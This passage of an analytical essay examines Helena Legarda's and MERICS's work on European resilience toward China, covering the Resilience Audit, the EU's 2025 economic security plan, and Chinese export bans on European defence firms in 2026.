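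Legarda recommends a strategy to "resist and limit" in the Indo-Pacific, where Europe is weakest. The EU had no military presence there, and after Britain left, France was the only member state able and willing to send warships to assert freedom of navigation. In practice, resistance would mean protesting prominently and working with others.

The method discourages European leaders from making the same demands everywhere, but its labels can mislead: "resist and limit" sounds forceful but applies where Europe is least able to do either. Relative power also changes, and by September 2024 Legarda was commenting on a German naval transit of the Taiwan Strait. A government using her method would have to repeat the assessment regularly.

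Legarda does not extend the method to technology, but others could. Europe would press hardest where China depends on European products and look for partners where other countries could easily replace European suppliers. This would help limit lost sales, since Europe would act alone only where it had few competitors.

### Why partners beyond the United States?

In 2018 Nouwens and Legarda treated the United States as a natural partner and named it alongside Australia and New Zealand as a country with which to coordinate export controls. In the 2020 chapter, Legarda wrote that cooperation in the Indo-Pacific should also include countries such as Japan, Australia, South Korea, Taiwan, India and Vietnam, whose interests there overlap with Europe's. She also worried that rising tension could lead the United States, a NATO ally, into military action against China.

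In *The Arctic, outer space and influence-building* (October 2025), Legarda describes the Trump administration as increasingly transactional and volatile towards its allies and says that full cooperation with it "seems unlikely at present". She suggests Britain, Canada and India as partners for Europe in space and the Arctic, and NATO as a place to monitor China and coordinate responses.

These partners could not simply replace the United States. India belongs to the BRICS group with China and Russia, so its help would probably be limited to particular issues. NATO depends heavily on American forces and cannot act without American agreement, so it is an awkward alternative to Washington, though it could be useful for sharing information.

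### Lost ground in space and the Arctic

In the same 2025 report, Legarda gives her most detailed account of what Europe loses by reacting late. Chinese strategists group outer space, the polar regions, cyberspace and the deep sea as "strategic new frontiers". This idea was established in China's military by the early 2010s, when Western governments still favoured engagement with Beijing. Legarda argues that Europeans continued to see space and the Arctic as shared domains for science and unwittingly helped China to establish itself in both.

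China opened its first permanent Arctic research station in 2004 in Norway's Svalbard archipelago. In 2016 the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a satellite ground station in Kiruna with the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation. The ground station closed in 2020 after Sweden became concerned about security. Another permanent research station has operated in Iceland since 2018. The European Space Agency trained astronauts with China and at first accepted an invitation to work on the Tiangong space station, but by 2023 it no longer planned to send anyone there.

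Legarda's military evidence is strongest for the ground stations and sea expeditions. The stations improve the accuracy of Beidou, which the PLA uses to target missiles. Chinese ships on Arctic research expeditions have surveyed the ocean and modelled how sound travels through it, which submarine crews need to know. She also quotes a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University that calls "military-civilian mixing" the main way for great powers to establish a military presence at the poles. The textbook shows how Chinese officers think about polar research, but not what any particular station does.

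European governments have since become stricter. Denmark turned down a Chinese offer for an abandoned naval base in Greenland, Finland refused to sell an airport in the north, and Norway blocked a sale of land on Svalbard. As Europe withdrew, Russia took over as China's main partner. Russia had been wary of letting China into its Arctic waters, but sanctions after its invasion of Ukraine left it short of money and technology. The two countries now plan a joint moon base and are developing the Northern Sea Route along Russia's Arctic coast. They flew bombers together near Alaska each year from 2022 to 2024.

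Legarda proposes closer screening of research with the ESA and of Chinese investment in the Arctic. This would have achieved more in 2004 than it can now because, as she observes, China needs partners most when it enters a new field and less once it can operate alone. Screening could still prevent new transfers, but it would not remove what China has already built or weaken its partnership with Russia.

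Her proposals for investment and rule-making look more promising, because they depend less on what China needs from Europe. She wants the EU to use programmes such as Horizon Europe and the European Defence Fund to pay for Arctic infrastructure and space capabilities. Two months after she published this, the EU opened part of Horizon Europe to defence work, but that part is an innovation scheme for companies and will not pay for infrastructure such as ports. She also wants member states to agree on a common view of China's activities, so that the EU can defend existing rules in space and the Arctic and help write new ones.

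In *Exploring strategic new frontiers, with Helena Legarda*, a MERICS podcast about the report, Legarda discussed how Europe could recover lost ground. In satellite navigation, Europe may have lost less than she and Nouwens had feared in 2018. In 2025 she wrote that more countries might choose Beidou if it could match its rivals at a lower price. Argentina, Egypt and South Africa had already signed agreements to use it, and Pakistan and Saudi Arabia had agreed to use it for military purposes.

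### Beijing's view of the contest

Legarda expects rivalry between the United States and China to outlast any trade deal. In her June 2025 article *China's Trump playbook pays off, for now* (Legarda, 2025), she argues that Chinese experts see the rivalry as structural, caused by the two countries' positions rather than by whoever is president. She cites a 2024 Tsinghua University survey in which over 87% of respondents agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development.

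She thinks Beijing is playing for time. American tariffs on China reached 145% in the spring of 2025, and Beijing retaliated each time. It also used its control of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need, to draw Washington into long negotiations. The resulting truces in Geneva and London did not address the deeper disputes, while China strengthened its position. Chinese leaders were betting that their public would tolerate more economic pain than Americans would and that Trump would back down.

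Beijing also courts Europe with what Legarda describes as a "charm offensive" intended to split Europe from the United States and weaken NATO while China keeps its partnership with Russia. Legarda and Drinhausen (2025), in *China Security and Risk Tracker 01/2025*, find a similar aim in China's first white paper on national security, published in May 2025. They expect Beijing to exploit dissatisfaction with Washington and to compromise less. An unsigned risk assessment in the same tracker reports that Beijing had so far offered mostly symbolic gestures, such as lifting sanctions on sitting members of the European Parliament, and had met with little success.

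In January 2026 Legarda's colleague Grzegorz Stec reported in *China and the EU-US rift* that some Chinese commentators saw the transatlantic quarrel over Greenland as an opening for closer relations with Europe. In return, some wanted the EU to abandon or scale down de-risking, its policy of reducing dangerous dependencies on China.

Legarda bases her claim that the strategy was working largely on how Beijing viewed the truces and on two opinion polls in which China had become more popular than the United States. This evidence doesn't show that any government had moved closer to China. She also says the situation could change if Washington adopted a coherent strategy, worked with allies or tightened its technology controls again.

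Events in 2026 fit her reading. When Trump visited Beijing in May, Xi agreed to limited purchases of farm products and Boeing aircraft. According to the unsigned risk assessment published alongside Insisa's article in *China Security and Risk Tracker 01/2026*, these were small concessions to gain time to build up Chinese industry and the PLA. MERICS published that assessment too, so it is not an independent check on her view.

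Legarda does not tell Europe what to do in her June 2025 article, but it is fair to infer that European governments should not mistake a truce for a settlement or cut their own technology programmes because tensions have eased. They would also have reason to ask what Beijing wants in return for friendlier relations. Her analysis does not establish how closely they should work with Washington. An ally that China wants to detach from the United States has reason to stay close to Washington, but also to prepare for American unreliability.

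### Closer to Washington, or a separate course?

Her colleagues Rebecca Arcesati and Antonia Hmaidi argue for coordination in their chapter of Bartsch, Fix and colleagues' *Staying focused* (2025). They say that democracies need to stay ahead of China in technologies such as AI, and that a rift between Europe and the United States would benefit Beijing. They want Washington to separate its security aims from its commercial ones, because many European governments see technology controls as an American demand. They also want the EU to develop its own export-control strategy, since governments that only react will increasingly have to follow Washington's decisions.

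Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States can require a foreign company to obtain an American licence for a product made abroad if the product contains American technology or was made using it. Most advanced products meet at least one of these conditions. The United States could therefore restrict a German company's exports to China without the German government's consent.

Weber and Leoni (2026), in *How Europe can resolve its Trump-China dilemma*, see more room for Europe to choose its own course. They think European leaders are wrong to believe they can manage Trump's volatility. In their view, Europe should accept that it is a middle power, able to act for itself but not to match the United States or China in most areas. It should build ties with many partners, including the South American trade bloc Mercosur and the members of the CPTPP, a trade pact of mainly Pacific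 countries. It should also engage China, with European leaders travelling to Beijing in joint delegations so that China cannot play them off against one another.

Legarda's 2020 method also starts from the limits of European power, and she too wants a united position and more partners. But she disagrees with Weber and Leoni about what Europe can expect from China. They call China a potentially "pivotal partner", above all because it could influence Russia over Ukraine, though they admit that Beijing has shown little willingness to do so. Legarda thinks Beijing will preserve its partnership with Russia while courting Europe. China and Russia have drawn closer in space and the Arctic since the invasion, which supports her caution.

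Weber and Leoni have the better argument on trade, where new agreements would reduce Europe's dependence on both powers. On advanced technology, Arcesati and Hmaidi's approach is more realistic because it accounts for American legal power. Legarda's writing on partners does not address this constraint. European and Asian governments could agree on their own rules for exporting chipmaking machines, for example, but their companies might still need American licences to sell them.

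Europe's strengths do not automatically make it independent either. Weber's *Europe's Strategic Indispensability and How to Leverage It* (2026) urges Europeans to think less about their vulnerabilities and more about what they do well. The Dutch company ASML makes some of the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment, which China badly wants. In 2018 the first Trump administration reportedly pressed the Dutch government not to license exports of ASML's best machines to China, and Washington later demanded wider controls. Although both powers needed ASML's equipment, the Netherlands still had to negotiate with Washington over who could buy it.

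## How well are European governments carrying this out?

*The Europe-China Resilience Audit* (Stec and Legarda, 2024) compared how well ten EU countries and the United Kingdom protect themselves against China. It found the Netherlands and Sweden the most resilient, meaning the best able to manage risks without compromising long-term development. Stec and Legarda conclude that uneven protection gives Beijing openings to exploit, and that governments are often reluctant to use the powers they have.

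### How the audit works

The ten EU countries are Czechia, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Stec and Legarda first listed the harm China could do to European interests, then identified the means it could use, judging partly by its past behaviour. From these they developed 98 indicators in four domains: economy, security, politics and society. The data mostly cover 2019 to 2024.

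The audit scores each country's vulnerability separately from its protective measures. For instance, Germany is more vulnerable than Lithuania to a loss of Chinese customers, because China buys 6.96% of Germany's exports and 0.62% of Lithuania's. A published plan to find other markets would count as a protective measure.

A country can be safe simply because it has few dealings with China. MERICS's *Profiling European countries' resilience towards China*, which accompanies the audit, attributes Lithuania's low vulnerability largely to Beijing's reprisals after the country agreed to host a Taiwanese representative office in 2021. Lithuania's defences are weaker than its low vulnerability suggests, since it reviews foreign investors only when they acquire more than 20% of a company.

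Stec and Legarda do not expect governments to eliminate every risk. They describe four ways to respond to a risk, which mobile networks can illustrate. A government could avoid the risk by banning Chinese equipment, mitigate it by keeping that equipment out of the most sensitive parts of the network, or transfer it by making network operators liable for any damage. It could also accept the risk and spend its money on something more urgent, as long as it does so deliberately.

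### Uneven protection

All 11 countries screen foreign investment, but they differ on which deals a buyer must report. Czechia and Spain have the lowest reporting thresholds. Five of the countries leave out some infrastructure sectors that the EU recommends covering. Screening came too late for some assets. The State Grid Corporation of China holds a stake in Italy's electricity grid, and Chinese investors still had a share in a British nuclear power plant.

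Export controls also vary in strictness, but comparison is difficult because countries report their dual-use exports differently. In *Avoiding a race to the bottom*, a later comment in the audit series, Arcesati compares France and Germany. Germany's licensed dual-use exports to China fell steadily in number and value between 2021 and 2024. The number of French licences stayed fairly stable, but their value doubled between 2022 and 2024, to around 16% of all French exports to China. Arcesati presumes that aerospace sales explain much of this, so the contrast may reflect what the two countries sell as much as how strict they are.

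She also cites European Commission data showing that governments refused licences for 0.03% of EU exports in 2022. Most exports never need a licence, so this figure doesn't show how often governments reject applications.

Only the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have institutions dedicated to knowledge security, meaning measures to keep sensitive research from foreign militaries and security services. In 2022, the Dutch set up a national contact point and Britain created a team to advise academics on foreign partnerships. Spain had no national guidelines on knowledge security, although it had gone beyond EU rules in controlling exports of quantum technology. Counting institutions can miss other kinds of protection, such as France's 2011 decree on security clearances for researchers.

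It is also hard to tell whether the institutions work. British and Chinese researchers wrote over 70,000 papers together on critical technologies between 2010 and 2023, the most of any country in the audit. MERICS sees this as a sign that Britain may not be implementing its guidelines well. But Britain issued the guidelines only in 2019, so many of those papers may predate them. Comparing the years before and after would be more informative.

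### The Netherlands and Hungary

In 2022 Huawei was involved in 72% of Dutch 5G infrastructure, the highest share in the audit, where the average was 34%. The Netherlands was still one of the two leaders in protective measures. Its strengths were in other areas, including knowledge security and expertise on China, which do not remove equipment that network operators have already installed.

A country's rules on 5G suppliers can be a poor guide to how much Chinese equipment its network contains. Sweden banned Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE from its 5G network in 2020. Czechia had no Huawei equipment in its 5G network in 2022, even though it had not issued rules that would allow it to restrict risky suppliers. The Dutch case is therefore a good reason to look at each field separately rather than rely on a country's overall rank. It is weaker evidence of a lack of political will, since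 the same government restricted sales of ASML's machines to China, albeit under American pressure.

Hungary is the better test of political will because in 2024 it had low thresholds for screening investments, rules on corporate due diligence and a ban on foreign funding of political parties, but Viktor Orbán's government wanted closer ties with Beijing. Hungary attracted 44% of Chinese direct investment in Europe in 2023, mostly in electric vehicles. In 2024 it signed a nuclear cooperation memorandum with China and an agreement on joint police patrols. At least 53% of its 5G networks ran on Huawei equipment, although European companies such as Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone had built them.

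Hungary's government could refuse investments but was looking for investors. Stec and Legarda conclude that strong legislation had not changed what Hungary did. They warn against a "toolbox mentality", in which Europeans focus on policy instruments and neglect the leadership needed to use them.

Hungary is an extreme case, but the problem appears in milder forms elsewhere. Germany published a strategy on China in 2023, yet its governing parties disagreed about how to deal with Beijing, and MERICS found little political will to sacrifice much for resilience. A 2019 EU recommendation on 5G gave governments political cover to exclude Chinese suppliers. Vasselier and Legarda point out in *European resilience will require a more proactive approach to partnerships* that, five years later, some had still not decided whether to ban Huawei.

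Stec and Legarda are right that Hungary's strict screening laws achieved little under Orbán, but unused laws still have some value. A new government that inherits such powers can apply them at once instead of having to legislate first.

### Counting the cost of inaction

Stec and Legarda think governments tend to do nothing when a threat seems unlikely, when they have not yet suffered anything similar, or when they expect expensive retaliation from China. Taking action hurts companies right away, and those companies can complain, while the harm from doing nothing may come years later, if at all.

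They therefore want officials to estimate both China's likely retaliation and the "cost of inaction", the potential long-term cost of neglecting a risk. Suppose a ministry sees a one-in-ten chance that a cut in Chinese supplies would cost the economy €20 billion. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of €2 billion, so spending €1 billion to remove the danger is worthwhile. If the chance is only one in 50, the expected cost falls to €400 million and the same spending looks wasteful.

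The answer depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well, and a minister could choose a figure that justifies a decision already made. Stec and Legarda do not say how to estimate it. But even a rough estimate would have some use, because a calculation that includes only retaliation leaves out the possible harm from doing nothing.

Their other proposals would improve the information behind such estimates. The EU's Joint Research Centre would review national measures every year, and governments would collect the most important data in a common format. An existing EU alert system for disinformation would also cover cases of coercion and interference.

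Voters would also have to accept the cost. Vasselier and Legarda note that neither the EU nor national governments have openly explained it to the public. They want governments to start making the case for a "security and resilience premium", an extra price people pay to be less exposed. They do not estimate its size.

### How much weight can the scores bear?

Stec and Legarda used public sources and interviews, so their data exclude work governments do internally. Poland, for example, may have been quietly assessing Chinese investment in the port of Gdynia, in which case it would look less prepared than it is.

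The scores are also relative to the highest-scoring country on each indicator, so the Netherlands could lead the group and still be badly protected. Stec and Legarda published overall scores for each category but withheld those for individual indicators, partly because a full list of a country's weak points could help someone exploit them. That precaution is sensible, but outsiders can't check how much any one indicator affected the result.

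The audit uses proxies for what could not be measured directly, and it acknowledges that political leadership is especially hard to quantify. Its most important claim, that tools achieve little without political will, therefore rests mainly on the country profiles and not on the 98 indicators. National experts reviewed those profiles, and the Hungarian one is persuasive. But the audit cannot show how much a given increase in political will would reduce a country's exposure.

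### The Commission's 2025 plan

The European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief take up much of this argument in *Strengthening EU economic security*, published in December 2025. They promise to move from a "reactive posture" to a more proactive one, and warn that governments and companies will sometimes have to "accept economic costs" in return for greater security.

Several of the measures would address gaps that Stec and Legarda had found. The Commission promised guidelines to make national investment screening more consistent, an evaluation of the dual-use export rules and a platform to help universities check foreign partners. It recommended that each government appoint a senior economic security adviser. It also planned to restrict high-risk suppliers in critical infrastructure through a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which would give national governments less say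 over Huawei.

In *Europe China 360°* (2026), Legarda's colleagues at MERICS called the plan "nothing short of a Copernican revolution" in the EU's economic posture, but expected some governments to oppose letting the Commission ban suppliers. The German Marshall Fund's *Too Little to Meet the Moment* was harsher. It said the plan acknowledged Europe's vulnerabilities but proposed no decisive measures, and predicted that many governments would resist sharing information.

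The critics have a point about the wording, since the Commission mostly promises to "explore", "assess" or "encourage". The new screening law is firmer evidence of progress, but it leaves decisions to national governments, so the EU still depends on the political will that Stec and Legarda found lacking.

### Is Europe calling too much a security risk?

Yang Na, a professor at Nankai University in China, thinks the EU already sees too many threats. In *Análisis de la securitización de las relaciones de la UE con China*, a 2026 article, she argues that the EU "securitises" its relations with China, or treats ordinary economic and technological questions as security matters. In her view, it does this to preserve a shrinking competitive advantage and partly to follow Washington. She attributes the policy largely to a misreading of China's intentions.

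The Commission's paper lends some support to the charge of commercial motives. It lists foreign factories that merely assemble parts as an economic security risk, and the Commission wants conditions on investment that encourage some foreign companies to transfer technology to Europe. Europeans have long complained when China does the same to them. Because the plan covers fertiliser and electric cars as well as military technology, Beijing can more easily dismiss all of it as protectionism.

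Yang's argument is much weaker on dual-use technology. She mentions the EU's wish to keep such technology from the Chinese military but does not address the evidence that the PLA draws on civilian companies and universities. She also describes China's position on the war in Ukraine as objective and impartial, but Arcesati reports that China shipped more than $4 billion of particularly sensitive dual-use goods to Russia in 2024.

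Yang expects economic interests to limit how far the EU goes. By the end of 2024 the Chinese battery maker CATL had invested more than €13 billion in Spain, Germany and Hungary, and American tariffs gave Europe another reason to keep trading with China. She recommends building trust through trade, climate policy and work in international institutions. China has about 90% of the world's capacity to process rare-earth magnets, which she sees as a reason to cooperate, but events in 2026 gave European arms manufacturers reason to look for other suppliers.

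### China's bans on European defence firms

On 24 April 2026 China's commerce ministry barred seven EU entities from receiving Chinese dual-use goods. They included the Belgian gunmaker FN Herstal, the German sensor company Hensoldt and the Czech arms company Excalibur Army, according to Thomson Reuters' *China includes seven EU entities in export control list* (2026). The ministry accused the seven of selling arms to Taiwan or otherwise cooperating with it. Hensoldt had delivered two air-defence radars to Taiwan. But the ban came a day after the EU had penalised 27 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong entities over Russia's war, and an economist quoted in ABS News Service's *China Retaliates Against EU with Export Controls on Defence and Aerospace Firms* (2026) thought it could be retaliation.

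In July, China banned dual-use exports to 14 European entities, a day after the EU put 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong on its sanctions list. China's commerce ministry said it was responding to the EU's "egregious acts" (MOFCOM, 2026). The ban's targets included the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, the Czech vehicle maker Tatra Trucks and a Polish technical university. It covers rare earths and permanent magnets unless Beijing gives special permission, according to S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026).

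China's response to the EU's 21st sanctions went much further than its earlier responses, as the Warsaw research institute OSW explains in *China hits Europe's defence industry in response to the EU's 21st sanctions*. OSW thinks Beijing targeted companies that matter to Europe's defence supply chains and wanted to weaken support for new EU trade measures planned for the autumn.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the damage Chinese export restrictions have done to the defence industry, but Joris Teer of the EUISS, the EU's security research institute, says it is greater than companies publicly admit. He adds that China can demand detailed information about products and production sites from firms that apply for a licence, which helps it find Europe's weak points.

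The bans show that confronting China can provoke retaliation, and that this may hurt European defence companies just as they are trying to produce more weapons. But the bans are only indirect evidence about Legarda's proposals, because China was responding to sanctions over Russia and did not cite investment screening or knowledge security. Some of the steps she favours may bring no reprisal. Italy faced none when it left China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme in 2023.

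The case for finding other suppliers early is stronger than the case for imposing sanctions early. A ban on magnets does little harm to a company that can buy them elsewhere, so earlier spending on other suppliers would have made this retaliation less damaging. Avoiding quarrels with Beijing would not have protected Europe in the same way, because Chinese restrictions on critical minerals had already disrupted European carmakers and defence companies in 2025, when Beijing was using the restrictions as leverage against Washington.

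Developing new suppliers takes time, and OSW reports that China is making it harder by restricting access to its technology and know-how. European governments would therefore do better to secure alternative supplies before a confrontation when they can. They won't always be able to, because they cannot delay sanctions over a war until new magnet factories open.

Fear of retaliation alone can also deter governments. OSW credits Chinese pressure with discouraging Germany from supporting EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024. Berlin has since moved closer to France. In October 2026 Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz wrote to the Commission's president calling for urgent action against practices that distort markets, according to *Expert warns EU '301-style' tool will backfire and erode sincerity in dialogue* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. German officials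 wanted a tool as powerful as the Section 301 tariffs that the United States uses against foreign trade practices.

Beijing had already promised a "resolute response" to such plans, according to AsiaOne's *China vows response if EU introduces moves targeting Chinese trade* (2026). It threatened retaliation again in November, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026). Signing a letter carries much less risk for Berlin than using the tool would. If the EU adopts such a tool, Germany's willingness to use it against China will better show whether Berlin now accepts the consequences it feared in 2024.
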